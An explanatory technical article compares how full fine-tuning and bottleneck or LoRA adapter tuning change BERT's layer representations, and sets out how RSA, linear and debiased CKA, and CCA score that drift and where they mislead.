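# How adapter tuning and full fine-tuning change each layer of a pretrained transformer, as measured by representational similarity

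## What do full fine-tuning and adapter tuning change in a transformer?

Fine-tuning takes a neural network already trained on a large and general body of data, called the *base model*, and trains it further to perform one particular task. A developer might take a network trained on books and encyclopedia articles and train it a little more to sort product reviews or answer questions about a passage. The developer can let every weight (trainable number) in the base model change, which is *full fine-tuning*, or keep those weights fixed and train a small added network called an *adapter*. The two methods often reach nearly the same accuracy. To find out whether they also leave the network in a similar internal state, researchers have compared, layer by layer, what the base model and the tuned model compute for the same text.

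### The base model

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Most of the early comparisons use BERT-base, the smaller of the two Google models introduced in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). BERT-base has 12 layers and about 110 million weights. Its software first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a vocabulary of 30,000. It then looks up a vector of 768 numbers for each token and adds information about the token's position. Each layer takes in one vector per token and outputs another of the same size.

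Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for each token. It scores each token's query against the keys of all tokens, turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and averages the values using those weights. BERT-base runs 12 of these operations in parallel in every layer and combines the results with another matrix. The second part, the feed-forward block, processes each token separately. In BERT-base, it expands the token's vector from 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a simple nonlinear function, and compresses the result back to 768.

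Around each part runs a skip connection, which adds the part's input to its output. Layer normalisation then brings the sum to a standard mean and spread and applies a trainable scale and offset to each coordinate. In the notation of Vaswani and colleagues, the result is

LayerNorm(x + Sublayer(x)),

where x is the incoming vector and Sublayer is either attention or the feed-forward block. Each part therefore supplies an addition to a vector that is already there. The matrices, offsets and normalisation settings of one BERT-base layer come to about 7.1 million weights, or 85 million for all twelve, and the lookup table for tokens accounts for most of the remainder.

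A token's *hidden representation* at a layer is the vector that the layer outputs for that token. BERT-base has twelve layers, so each token has twelve hidden representations, and each depends on the surrounding text as well as the token. In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) write a word's representation as h, with a superscript for the layer and a subscript for the word. When BERT splits a word into several tokens, they average the tokens' vectors. To represent a whole input by one vector, researchers either average its tokens' vectors or use the vector of the classification token that BERT places at the start of every input.

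Pretraining gives these vectors their content. Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, with no human labels. In the main exercise, the training program picked 15 per cent of the tokens, replaced most of them with a blank marker, and had the model predict the originals from the context on both sides. In a second exercise, the model predicted whether one stretch of text followed another. Predicting missing words well requires a good deal of information about grammar and meaning, which is roughly what researchers mean by pretrained knowledge.

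### Full fine-tuning

To adapt BERT to a classification task, a developer adds only an output layer, which takes the last hidden representation of the classification token and has 768 new weights for each possible label. The whole network is then trained on labelled examples. Each training step moves all 110 million weights slightly, each in the direction that would reduce the error. For the tasks in GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, Devlin and colleagues kept these steps small with learning rates between 0.00002 and 0.00005, and went through the training data three times. They report that any of their results can be replicated from the pretrained model in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's specialised processors.

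Full fine-tuning can change every part of the model, including the token embedding table, the attention matrices and the feed-forward blocks. These weights are trained together, so later layers can adjust to changes in earlier ones. Full fine-tuning also produces a complete new model for every task. This practical drawback motivated the first adapters for language models more than concern about what happens inside the network did.

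### The bottleneck adapter

Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, proposed to leave the pretrained matrices alone and to insert small trainable networks between them. Their design is the *bottleneck adapter*. It takes a vector h of 768 numbers and returns another of the same length:

h′ = h + W_up f(W_down h).

The matrix W_down first compresses h to a much shorter vector of length m, the width of the adapter. A nonlinear function f then acts on each of the m numbers, and W_up expands the result back to 768. Finally, the adapter's own skip connection adds the original h. (The formula omits two small offset vectors, one for each matrix.)

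Every transformer layer receives two adapters, one after attention and one after the feed-forward block, which makes 24 in BERT-base. Their exact position matters for what follows. Each adapter acts on the output of its sublayer before the transformer's own skip connection adds the sublayer's input. If s stands for Sublayer(x), the layer's earlier formula becomes

LayerNorm(x + s + W_up f(W_down s)).

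Only the last term is new. If it is zero and the normalisation settings have not changed, the layer computes exactly what it did before.

Houlsby and colleagues drew the initial adapter weights at random from a distribution centered on zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the term each adapter adds is tiny at first and the adapter starts as an approximate identity function. They found that smaller initial values worked equally well, but large ones degraded performance and could make training fail.

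Besides the adapters, the usual recipe trains the output layer, which is new, and the scale and offset settings of the layer normalisations, which come from the pretrained model. BERT-base has only about 40,000 of these normalisation settings, but they have more influence than their number suggests. When Houlsby and colleagues trained them without any adapters, performance on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, fell by only about 4 per cent. Adapter tuning therefore usually changes a small part of the base model, although it leaves the large matrices as they were.

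The number of trainable weights follows from the formula. An adapter of width m in a model with vectors of length d has 2md weights in its two matrices and m + d in its offsets. At width 64 in BERT-base that is 98,304 plus 832, or 99,136 weights, and 24 such adapters have about 2.4 million. He, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adapter-based Tuning for Pretrained Language Model Adaptation*, whose comparison of representations is central to this subject, give the shares for three widths:

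| Adapter width | Weights in one adapter | Weights in 24 adapters | Share of 110 million, by the formula | Share according to He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 99,136 | 2.4 million | 2.2% | 2% |
| 128 | 197,504 | 4.7 million | 4.3% | 4% |
| 256 | 394,240 | 9.5 million | 8.6% | 6% |

The figures agree in the first two rows but not in the third. Doubling the width nearly doubles the count, so 8.6 per cent is the more plausible figure for two full adapters in each layer. The difference matters little in practice, but it means the widest adapters in this literature add somewhat more parameters than the usual summary implies.

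Adapter tuning comes close to full fine-tuning in accuracy on these benchmarks. On GLUE, Houlsby and colleagues obtained an average score of 80.0 with adapters and 80.4 with full fine-tuning, using the 24-layer version of BERT and choosing the best adapter width for each task. On MNLI, BERT-base reached 83.7 per cent accuracy with adapters of width 64 and 84.4 per cent with full fine-tuning. Training only the top layer of BERT-base, which involves about four times as many weights as the adapters, gave 77.8 per cent. The similar performance of adapters and full fine-tuning makes their internal effects worth comparing. If one method had failed to learn the task, it would be no surprise to find its representations unchanged.

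### LoRA and the word "adapter"

The word "adapter" has since acquired a wider meaning. *Adapters* (2023), which describes a software library for such methods, uses it for a broad family of techniques that train few parameters and keep them in separable modules, and lists bottleneck adapters as an early member. Another member is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Hu, Shen and colleagues developed at Microsoft and described in *LoRA* (2021). LoRA keeps a pretrained weight matrix W fixed and trains an addition to it, BA, without inserting a new layer. The existing layer then multiplies its input by W + BA. A has only r rows and B only r columns. The number r, called the *rank*, limits how many independent directions the update can use. For one 768-by-768 matrix in BERT-base, a rank-8 update has 12,288 trainable weights, compared with 589,824 in the matrix itself. B starts at zero, so the model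 is initially identical to the base model. Because BA has the same shape as W, the developer can add the two after training and run a network of the original form, with no extra computation. A bottleneck adapter cannot be merged this way because a nonlinear function sits between its two matrices.

### Why comparing weights is not enough

The difference between a model's weights before and after tuning is a poor measure of how much the model has changed. Bottleneck adapter tuning freezes the pretrained weights, so their difference is zero, or nearly zero if the normalisation parameters are included, whether the adapter has learned nothing or transformed the model's behaviour. The adapter's own weights can't be compared this way because the base model has no corresponding weights. With LoRA, the pretrained matrices are identical to the base model's before merging and different afterwards, even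 though the network computes the same function in both cases, apart from rounding.

A frozen layer can produce a new output if it receives a new input, which the subtraction misses. If a developer places adapters only in the third layer of BERT-base and trains nothing else in the twelve layers, the first two layers compute exactly what they did before. The third layer's output changes, so the fourth layer applies the same attention and feed-forward weights to different vectors. Its output changes too, partly because the skip connections carry the change forward and partly because attention may now favour different tokens. The same happens in every later layer. With adapters throughout the network, each layer's output reflects both the changes in its input and the effect of its own adapters.

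When Houlsby and colleagues removed all the trained adapters from a tuned BERT-base without retraining it, accuracy on MNLI dropped to 37 per cent, about what a model would score by always giving the most common answer. The test is somewhat harsh, because the output layer had been trained on vectors that the adapters had modified. Even so, it indicates that the tuned model's performance on the task depends heavily on how the adapters change the hidden representations.

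Weight differences are a doubtful guide to how much a model's behaviour has changed, even where every weight can move, since a large change in one direction may affect the output far less than a small change in another. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) tested this in *RL's Razor* with a small image-classification network. They pretrained it on two tasks, continued training on one by several methods, and recorded how much performance fell on the other. Three measures of weight change each accounted for between 34 and 58 per cent of the variation in that drop, while a measure of how far the model's output probabilities had moved on the new task accounted for 96 per cent. Two simple distances between hidden activations accounted for 52 and 55 per cent, no better than the best weight measure. The network had only three layers and was not a transformer, so the figures may not apply to transformers,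 but they give some reason for caution about measures of representations as well as of weights.

### Drift and forgetting

Researchers therefore feed the same inputs to the base model and the tuned model, collect the hidden representations at a given layer of each, and score their similarity, usually with RSA or CKA. *Drift* is the loss of similarity between the tuned model and the base model at the same layer on the same inputs. The definition works for full fine-tuning, bottleneck adapters and LoRA alike because it compares layer outputs, whichever weights produced them. Drift at the ninth layer can result from changes in any layer up to and including the ninth, so it does not show that training altered the ninth layer's own weights.

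Researchers study drift largely because they worry about *forgetting*, a fall after task training in performance on something the base model could do. With adapter tuning, the developer can restore the base model exactly by removing the adapters, provided the original normalisation settings were kept. This is what Houlsby and colleagues mean when they say the method has "perfect memory" of previous tasks. With its adapters in place, however, the tuned model may well have lost abilities that the base model had.

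He and colleagues started from Mixout, a training technique that keeps returning randomly chosen weights to their pretrained values. Mixout's inventors had reported that staying near those values avoids forgetting. Adapter tuning hardly changes the pretrained weights, so He and colleagues suspected that it would have a similar benefit. Comparing weights could not test this idea, so they compared representations. Merchant and colleagues had made the same kind of comparison a year earlier to find out whether fine-tuning preserves, reinforces or erases the linguistic information in BERT. A small classifier trained to detect one grammatical feature can show whether that feature is still present, but it can miss every other change in the vectors. A similarity score can be computed without choosing a feature in advance.

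If a tuned model produced exactly the same representations as the base model for every possible input, it would keep all the information in them, and any loss of ability would have to come from the new output layer. In practice, tuning changes the representations, and a similarity score measures the size of the change but not which information was gained or lost. A layer that has gained information about the new task can show the same amount of drift as one that has lost information about grammar.

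## How do RSA and CKA score the similarity of two layers?

RSA and CKA both measure how similar each token's hidden representation is to every other token's within the base model, repeat the measurement within the tuned model, and compare the two sets of results. If training had rotated all the tuned vectors together, tokens that were close together before would still be close together, so the rotation would not affect the scores. Subtracting each token's base vector from its tuned vector would instead give a large difference for every token.

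### Where the idea came from

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, proposed an early version of RSA. They computed the Euclidean distance between the activation vectors for every pair of inputs in each network, then correlated the two lists of distances. They were responding to a debate about the philosopher Paul Churchland's suggestion that a network captures similarity of meaning by the closeness of its activation vectors. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had objected that nobody could establish whether two networks had similar spaces without first matching up their dimensions. Laakso and Cottrell answered that distances could be compared without this matching.

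They tried this on small networks that sorted 627 colour samples into five colour categories. They encoded the samples in four ways and trained five networks on each encoding. The hidden layers of networks trained on the same encoding had correlations above 0.87. For three of the encodings, hidden layers also had correlations above 0.8 across encodings. The fourth encoding numbered the samples in order. Its raw inputs were almost uncorrelated with those of the other three, but the hidden layers of networks trained on it correlated only somewhat less strongly with the hidden layers of the other networks.

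The name representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. In *Representational similarity analysis*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008) wanted to compare brain recordings with computational models, but a model's units have no obvious counterparts among a brain scanner's channels. They proposed turning each set of activity patterns into a matrix of dissimilarities between stimuli and comparing the matrices.

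RSA is still a family of methods. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark of similarity measures, describes it as a choice of two functions. The inner function computes the entries of each matrix, and the outer function compares the two matrices. Laakso and Cottrell used Euclidean distance as the inner function. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) reports that the neuroscientists proposed the Spearman correlation as the outer function, which uses only the rank order of the entries. The studies of BERT made other choices, and these choices affect which changes the score can detect.

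### RSA as used on BERT

Merchant and colleagues used cosine similarity inside and Pearson correlation outside. Their procedure for one layer is as follows.

1. Feed the same texts to the base model and the tuned model, and pick 5,000 of the tokens at random.
2. Collect the hidden representation of each token from the chosen layer of each model.
3. Within each model, compute the cosine similarity of every pair of tokens. For vectors a and b this is a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. The result is one 5,000-by-5,000 matrix per model.
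4. Keep only the entries above the diagonal, since the matrix is symmetric and every token has a cosine of 1 with itself. This leaves 12,497,500 numbers per model.
5. Compute the Pearson correlation between the two lists.

The correlation is the RSA score. It is 1 if the tuned model's cosines are an exact increasing linear function of the base model's, and it can be negative. Pearson correlation does not depend on the mean or spread of each list, so the score falls only if the pattern of similarities changes. If fine-tuning raised every cosine by 0.2, for example, the score would stay the same.

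RSA doesn't involve training a classifier that could overfit. Merchant and colleagues caution, however, that it can pick up signals in the vectors that don't affect the model's behaviour. To reduce this risk, they pretrained BERT from scratch three times, fine-tuned each copy, and averaged the scores.

### Linear CKA

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) to compare neural networks. The usual version is linear CKA.

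1. Put the base model's vectors in a matrix X and the tuned model's in a matrix Y, with one row per input and one column per coordinate, or *feature*. The rows must be in the same order in both matrices.
2. Centre each matrix by subtracting from every column its own mean.
3. Compute

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖).

The superscript T marks a transposed matrix, and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of YᵀX is proportional to the covariance between one feature of the tuned model and one feature of the base model. The numerator adds up the squared covariances of all such pairs, and the denominator rescales the sum so that identical representations score 1. The score can't fall below 0 because the numerator is a sum of squares.

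This formula compares features, but comparing inputs gives the same result. The Gram matrix K = XXᵀ has one row and one column per input and contains the inner product of every pair of centred base vectors. L = YYᵀ is its counterpart for the tuned model. Multiplying K and L entry by entry and summing the products gives ‖YᵀX‖², so linear CKA is the cosine similarity of the two Gram matrices, each treated as one long list of numbers. RSA on BERT instead takes the correlation between two matrices of cosines.

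The choice between the two forms depends on how much computation each requires. With 5,000 tokens and 768 features, a Gram matrix has 25 million entries, while YᵀX has about 590,000. For this reason, *Beyond Output Matching* (2026), which uses CKA to train a low-precision copy of a language model, computes CKA from the feature matrices.

Many papers write CKA in terms of the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), a statistic for testing whether two sets of variables are independent:

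HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) HSIC(L, L)).

Here n is the number of inputs, tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and H = I − 11ᵀ/n is the centring matrix, with I the identity matrix and 1 a column of ones. The factors of (n − 1)² cancel. In this form, K and L can hold the values of any valid similarity function, or *kernel*, instead of inner products. Kornblith and colleagues also tried exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²), which gives more weight to near neighbours when σ is small. They set σ to a fraction of the median distance between inputs and got results close to linear CKA in most experiments. Nearly all later work uses the linear version.

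The centring step comes from earlier work on choosing kernels for classifiers. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) shows why it is needed, using two groups of points, one at (−1, 0) labelled −1 and one at (1, 0) labelled +1. The kernel is the inner product plus 1. With half the points in each group, the uncentred alignment between this kernel and the labels is only 0.707, although a straight line separates the groups perfectly. The centred alignment is 1. Adding 1 to every inner product is equivalent to giving every point the same extra coordinate, which centring removes.

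### Four vectors on which the measures disagree

The two measures can give opposite verdicts on the same change. Suppose the base model gives four inputs the vectors

a = (1, 0), b = (0, 1), c = (−1, 0), d = (0, −1),

and consider two possible tuned models. One adds (3, 0) to every vector, which produces (4, 0), (3, 1), (2, 0) and (3, −1). The other triples the first coordinate, which produces (3, 0), (0, 1), (−3, 0) and (0, −1). RSA needs the cosines of the six pairs:

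| Pair | Base model | After adding (3, 0) | After tripling the first coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0 | 0.949 | 0 |
| a, c | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| a, d | 0 | 0.949 | 0 |
| b, c | 0 | 0.949 | 0 |
| b, d | −1 | 0.8 | −1 |
| c, d | 0 | 0.949 | 0 |

For the added vector, the mean cosine is −0.333 in the base model and 0.932 in the tuned one. Multiplying the paired deviations from these means and adding up the products gives 0.0649. The squared deviations sum to 1.333 and 0.0232. The RSA score is therefore

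0.0649 / √(1.333 × 0.0232) ≈ 0.37.

The score falls because the pattern of cosines has changed. Pearson correlation ignores their general rise. In the base model, a and c point in opposite directions, as do b and d. After the shift, a and c point in the same direction and are the most similar pair, while b and d are the least similar.

This shift does not affect CKA. Centring subtracts the mean of the shifted vectors, (3, 0), which restores the base vectors, so the score is exactly 1.

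With the tripled coordinate the result is reversed. The two columns of cosines are identical, so RSA gives 1. For CKA, both sets of vectors already have a mean of zero, and the three matrices are diagonal:

- XᵀX has 2 and 2 on its diagonal, so its norm is √(4 + 4) ≈ 2.83.
- YᵀY has 18 and 2, so its norm is √(324 + 4) ≈ 18.11.
- YᵀX has 6 and 2, so its squared norm is 36 + 4 = 40.

The CKA score is 40 / (2.83 × 18.11) ≈ 0.78. It reflects how the variance across the four inputs shifts from an equal split between the two axes in the base model to nine-tenths along the first axis in the tuned model.

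RSA gives a perfect score here partly because the base vectors lie on the axes. If they are instead (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1), tripling the first coordinate changes the angles between them and lowers RSA to about 0.59, while CKA stays at 0.78. Cosine RSA can therefore detect stretching only when it changes the angles between vectors.

Cosine RSA measures whether the same pairs of inputs still have vectors that point in relatively similar directions from the origin. Linear CKA measures whether the inputs' vectors still deviate from their average in the same pattern, giving more weight to large deviations. A method that adds nearly the same vector to every token, as a bottleneck adapter can, may therefore score low on RSA but high on CKA.

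Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that RSA and CKA are largely equivalent once RSA includes a centring step. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, states this for linear and nonlinear variants. The scores for BERT are still not interchangeable. Centring the vectors first would raise RSA to 1 for the shifted set, matching CKA. It would not help with the tripled set, because that set has the same cosine matrix as the base model, and no later step can recover the vector lengths that cosine discards.

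### What each measure ignores

A measure is *invariant* to a change if making that change to one model's vectors never alters the score. The following table gives the invariances of cosine RSA, linear CKA, and canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older statistical method that several earlier studies of neural networks used.

| Change to all of one model's vectors | Cosine RSA | Linear CKA | CCA |
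|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect them together | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply them all by the same positive number | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Add the same vector to each | Can change | No effect | No effect |
| Multiply different inputs' vectors by different positive numbers | No effect | Can change | Can change |
| Stretch some features more than others | Can change | Can change | No effect |

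Rot, reflection and stretching can be combined to make any *invertible linear map*, which is multiplication by a matrix that another matrix can undo. None of these maps changes a CCA score, but some change linear CKA, as the tripled coordinate shows. *AttnDiff* (2026), which uses CKA to recognise copied language models, proves that CKA is invariant to rotation and uniform scaling and notes that this does not generally extend to rescaling individual features. *POUR* (2025), a paper on removing learned information from networks, proves that slight stretching changes CKA little. For example, stretching the first coordinate of the four vectors by 10 per cent leaves CKA at 0.996.

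*Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) lists "orthogonal projections" among the changes that CKA ignores. CKA does ignore rotations and reflections, but a projection that discards a dimension affects the score. For example, flattening the four vectors onto the first axis lowers it to 0.71. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) describes RSA as sensitive to rotation. This is true if the inner function is Pearson correlation, but not for the cosine version used on BERT. Pearson correlation subtracts from each vector the average of its own coordinates, and that average depends on the choice of axes.

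CKA can miss drift because it ignores rotation. *Exploring Representation Invariance in Finetuning* (2025) treats every rotated and uniformly scaled copy of the pretrained representations as equivalent to the original, since CKA between them is 1. The copies contain the same information, but the base model's next layer multiplies each coordinate by fixed weights and would generally compute something different from a rotated input. A CKA of 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that the rest of the base model could still use the tuned layer's output.

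### Why canonical correlation fell out of favour

CCA finds a weighted sum of the base model's features and a weighted sum of the tuned model's features that correlate as strongly as possible across inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations. Its wider invariance is arguably reasonable, because if an invertible linear map changes a layer's output, the next layer's weight matrix can undo the map exactly and the network computes the same function as before.

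Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure invariant to invertible linear maps gives all representations the same score when there are at least as many features as inputs and the input vectors are linearly independent. With 500 inputs and 768 features, for example, some invertible map turns the 500 vectors of one network into the 500 vectors of any other, so every network gets the same score, trained or not. This is a problem for BERT when researchers use one vector per example and a small test set, but not when they compare 5,000 tokens.

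Their other objection was that the amount of variance along a direction matters, both for how networks train and for which features different networks share. The difference from CCA becomes clear when each representation is split into principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation. Let uᵢ be the pattern of the i-th base component across the inputs, scaled to length 1, and λᵢ its variance. Let vⱼ and μⱼ be the same quantities for the tuned model. Then

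CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² √Σⱼ μⱼ²).

Without the weights λᵢ and μⱼ, the numerator is the sum of squared correlations that CCA uses. CCA therefore counts a component with a thousandth of the variance as much as the largest one, while it has almost no effect on CKA. This makes CKA less sensitive to noise in minor components, but also to changes confined to low-variance directions. A few outlying features or inputs can also dominate the CKA score.

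The test that did most for CKA's reputation involved ten small image-classification networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights. For each layer of one network, Kornblith and colleagues looked for the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was the one at the same depth. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3 per cent of the time. Two versions of CCA managed 1.4 and 10.6 per cent. SVCCA, which discards low-variance components before applying CCA, reached at most 15.1 per cent. (Because of that first step SVCCA no longer ignores every invertible linear map, as *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) points out.)

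The results for transformers, in the paper's appendix, are much less one-sided. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten translation models and compared the 12 sublayers of their encoders, taking the vectors at four different points within each sublayer:

| Where the vectors were taken | CCA, mean squared correlation | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|
| After layer normalisation | 87.8% | 78.6% |
| After the trainable scale | 87.8% | 95.6% |
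| After attention or the feed-forward block | 95.3% | 86.0% |
| After the skip connection | 95.2% | 73.6% |

CCA did better at three of the four points, although it missed a regular difference in feature scale between attention and feed-forward sublayers that CKA detected. Its failure on image networks is therefore not a good reason to distrust it on transformers. The theorem about small samples and the judgement that variance should count are better reasons.

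Matching layers between independently trained networks is also a different task from measuring how much tuning changes a layer. A tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so the researcher already knows which layers correspond and needs to measure how far apart they have moved. CKA's success at matching layers does not show that the size of its score measures that distance well.

### Reading curves and heat maps

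Researchers usually measure drift by comparing each layer of the base model with the same layer of the tuned model and plotting the similarity scores against depth. A layer's drift is the gap between its score and 1. If the tuned model's embeddings and first few layers are frozen and contain no adapters, those layers score exactly 1.

If similarity drops from the seventh layer to the eighth, the eighth layer's own training may have caused the drop, or the layer may have amplified a small difference from earlier layers. Similarity can also rise again if a later layer shrinks the differences that reach it. To find out which layers need to change, a researcher has to freeze some of them and measure the effect on the task, as Merchant and colleagues did alongside their RSA analysis.

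A score of 0.8 in RSA does not mean the same amount of drift as 0.8 in CKA. Murphy and colleagues show that ordinary CKA tends to be too high when there are few inputs relative to features. Two curves are comparable if they use the same measure, the same inputs and the same kind of vector. Merchant and colleagues plotted separate curves for Wikipedia sentences and for text from the tuning task, since a model may treat the two differently.

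A heat map shows the similarity score for each pair of layers as a coloured square. *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers* (Phang, Liu and Bowman, 2021) uses four kinds of heat map, all based on linear CKA between classification-token vectors. The paper illustrates them with ALBERT, a variant of BERT whose layers all share one set of weights, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another.

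- **Base model against itself.** The diagonal is 1 by definition. Neighbouring layers are very similar, and the similarity fades gradually with distance. This map gives a sense of scale, because it shows how much the representation changes from layer to layer without any tuning.
- **Tuned model against base model.** The diagonal of this map is the same-layer curve. The other squares show whether a tuned layer that no longer resembles its counterpart resembles some other base layer. In ALBERT, the later tuned layers were unlike every layer of the base model, so tuning had not merely moved the old representations to a different depth.
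- **Tuned model against itself.** ALBERT's map had two bright blocks along the diagonal, roughly the first 10 layers and the last 14, with low similarity between them. A block means that the representation changes little from one layer to the next within it. On its own it says nothing about drift, since the base model does not appear in this map.
- **One tuned model against another trained with a different random seed.** The same two blocks appeared, which suggests that separate training runs had arrived at similar late representations.

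Some patterns in a heat map come from the architecture. In an image network with skip connections, Kornblith and colleagues found a regular grid, because vectors taken after a skip connection resembled one another but vectors taken inside the blocks did not. Transformers also have skip connections, so two studies of the same layer can get different scores just because they use vectors from different points in it.

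## What can make a similarity score misleading?

Ordinary CKA can be close to 1 for two unrelated representations if the comparison uses too few inputs. It can also stay high after most directions in a layer have changed, or fall almost to zero because the representation of one input has moved. RSA has some of the same weaknesses. Some errors affect both adapters and full fine-tuning, but others can favour one method.

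### Too few inputs

Suppose two models have nothing in common. For each of n inputs, each model outputs d independent random numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their CKA ought to be 0. In practice it depends on the entries of the two Gram matrices, K and L. (Centring changes little here, because the vectors already average about zero.)

- A diagonal entry is the inner product of an input's vector with itself. It is a sum of d squares and comes to about d in both models. The n diagonal products therefore add about nd² to the numerator of CKA.
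- The other entries average 0 and have variance d. Their signs in K are unrelated to their signs in L, so their products roughly cancel.
- The squared norm of K is about nd² from the diagonal plus n²d from the other entries, or nd(n + d). The same holds for L, so the denominator is also about nd(n + d).

The score is therefore

CKA ≈ nd² / (nd(n + d)) = d / (n + d).

At BERT-base's 768 dimensions this is about 0.88 for 100 inputs, 0.43 for 1,000 and 0.13 for 5,000.

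Real layers have less inflation than this, because their variance is spread unevenly over the 768 directions. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component, the effective number of dimensions is γ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², known as the participation ratio. It equals d when all the variances are equal and 1 when a single direction has all the variance. Repeating the calculation with unequal variances gives γ / (n + γ) when both models have the same γ, and otherwise

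√( γ₁/(n + γ₁) × γ₂/(n + γ₂) ).

Ordinary CKA can bias a comparison of tuning methods in favour of whichever method leaves more dimensions in use. Suppose a base layer has 50 effective dimensions, adapter tuning keeps all 50, and full fine-tuning reduces them to 5 because the task has only a few labels. With 100 inputs, the adapter-tuned layer would score about 0.33 and the fully fine-tuned layer about 0.13, even if neither kept any of the original pattern.

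Murphy and colleagues demonstrated the problem by comparing the layers of two image-recognition networks with three people's brain scans for 720 pictures, then shuffling the scans so that they no longer matched the pictures. Ordinary CKA was only slightly higher for the correct order than for the shuffled one. With magnetic recordings of brain activity, it was no higher. A researcher measuring drift can run the same check by shuffling the rows of the tuned model's matrix. Any similarity that remains is unrelated to how the two models represent particular inputs.

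### The debiased estimator

Debiased CKA removes the diagonal, which caused the inflation. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, set out the steps. First, set every diagonal entry of K and L to zero. Then centre each matrix with a modified formula. For i ≠ j,

K̃ᵢⱼ = Kᵢⱼ − (rᵢ + rⱼ)/(n − 2) + t/((n − 1)(n − 2)),

where rᵢ is the sum of row i and t is the sum of the whole matrix. The diagonal stays at zero. The debiased HSIC is

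HSIC(K, L) = Σᵢ≠ⱼ K̃ᵢⱼ L̃ᵢⱼ / (n(n − 3)),

which takes the place of the ordinary HSIC in the formula for CKA.

A diagonal entry is the squared length of one input's vector, so it is positive in every model. The product of two diagonal entries therefore always raises the score, even when the models have nothing in common. Without the diagonal, the score depends only on pairs of different inputs and averages about zero for unrelated models, though individual scores can be slightly negative by chance. In Murphy and colleagues' experiment, debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled scans and slightly positive for the correctly ordered ones. RSA as used on BERT does not have this bias because it keeps only the entries above the diagonal.

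The correction also makes it possible to compute CKA in small batches when the activations for a whole dataset would not fit in memory, as in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020).

Wang and colleagues found that noise can raise ordinary CKA. They gave a language model 1,024 picture captions, asked it to imagine each scene, and compared its hidden representations with an image model's representations of the pictures. Adding random noise to the language model's vectors or shuffling the captions relative to the pictures increased ordinary CKA but not debiased CKA. Noise probably raises ordinary CKA by spreading variance over more directions, which increases γ.

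Noise can also make similar representations look different. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives that when a k-dimensional representation is compared with a copy of itself under strong noise, ordinary CKA falls to at most about √(k/n), where n is the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, that is 0.1. Together, the two results suggest that noise moves ordinary CKA towards a level set by the sample size, raising the score if the models were unrelated and lowering it if they were alike.

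Debiasing corrects for having few inputs but not for having few features. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, studied recordings in which electrodes pick up only some of a brain region's neurons. They showed that debiased CKA is then too low by a factor of roughly

1 / √( (1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂) ),

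where Q₁ and Q₂ are the numbers of neurons sampled. For two perfectly aligned populations with 300 effective dimensions and 200 sampled neurons each, the expected score is about 0.40 instead of 1. Their estimator also removes the terms that pair a neuron with itself. Studies of BERT normally use all 768 features and don't need this second correction, but a researcher who saved memory by sampling different coordinates from each model would overestimate drift.

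### A few directions can decide the score

Because CKA weights principal components by their variance, a few directions can have most of the influence, and more inputs do not help. Imagine a layer with one direction of variance 100 and 767 directions of variance 1. The large direction has 12 per cent of the total variance. If tuning leaves it alone and replaces the patterns along all the others with unrelated ones, CKA is still about

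100² / (100² + 767) ≈ 0.93.

In some current language models, the variance is far more concentrated in a few components. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports that in models with very large middle-layer activations, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B, one or two components account for 50 to 90 per cent of the variance in those layers. In models whose activations grow gradually, such as Llama-3-8B, it takes hundreds of components to reach the same share.

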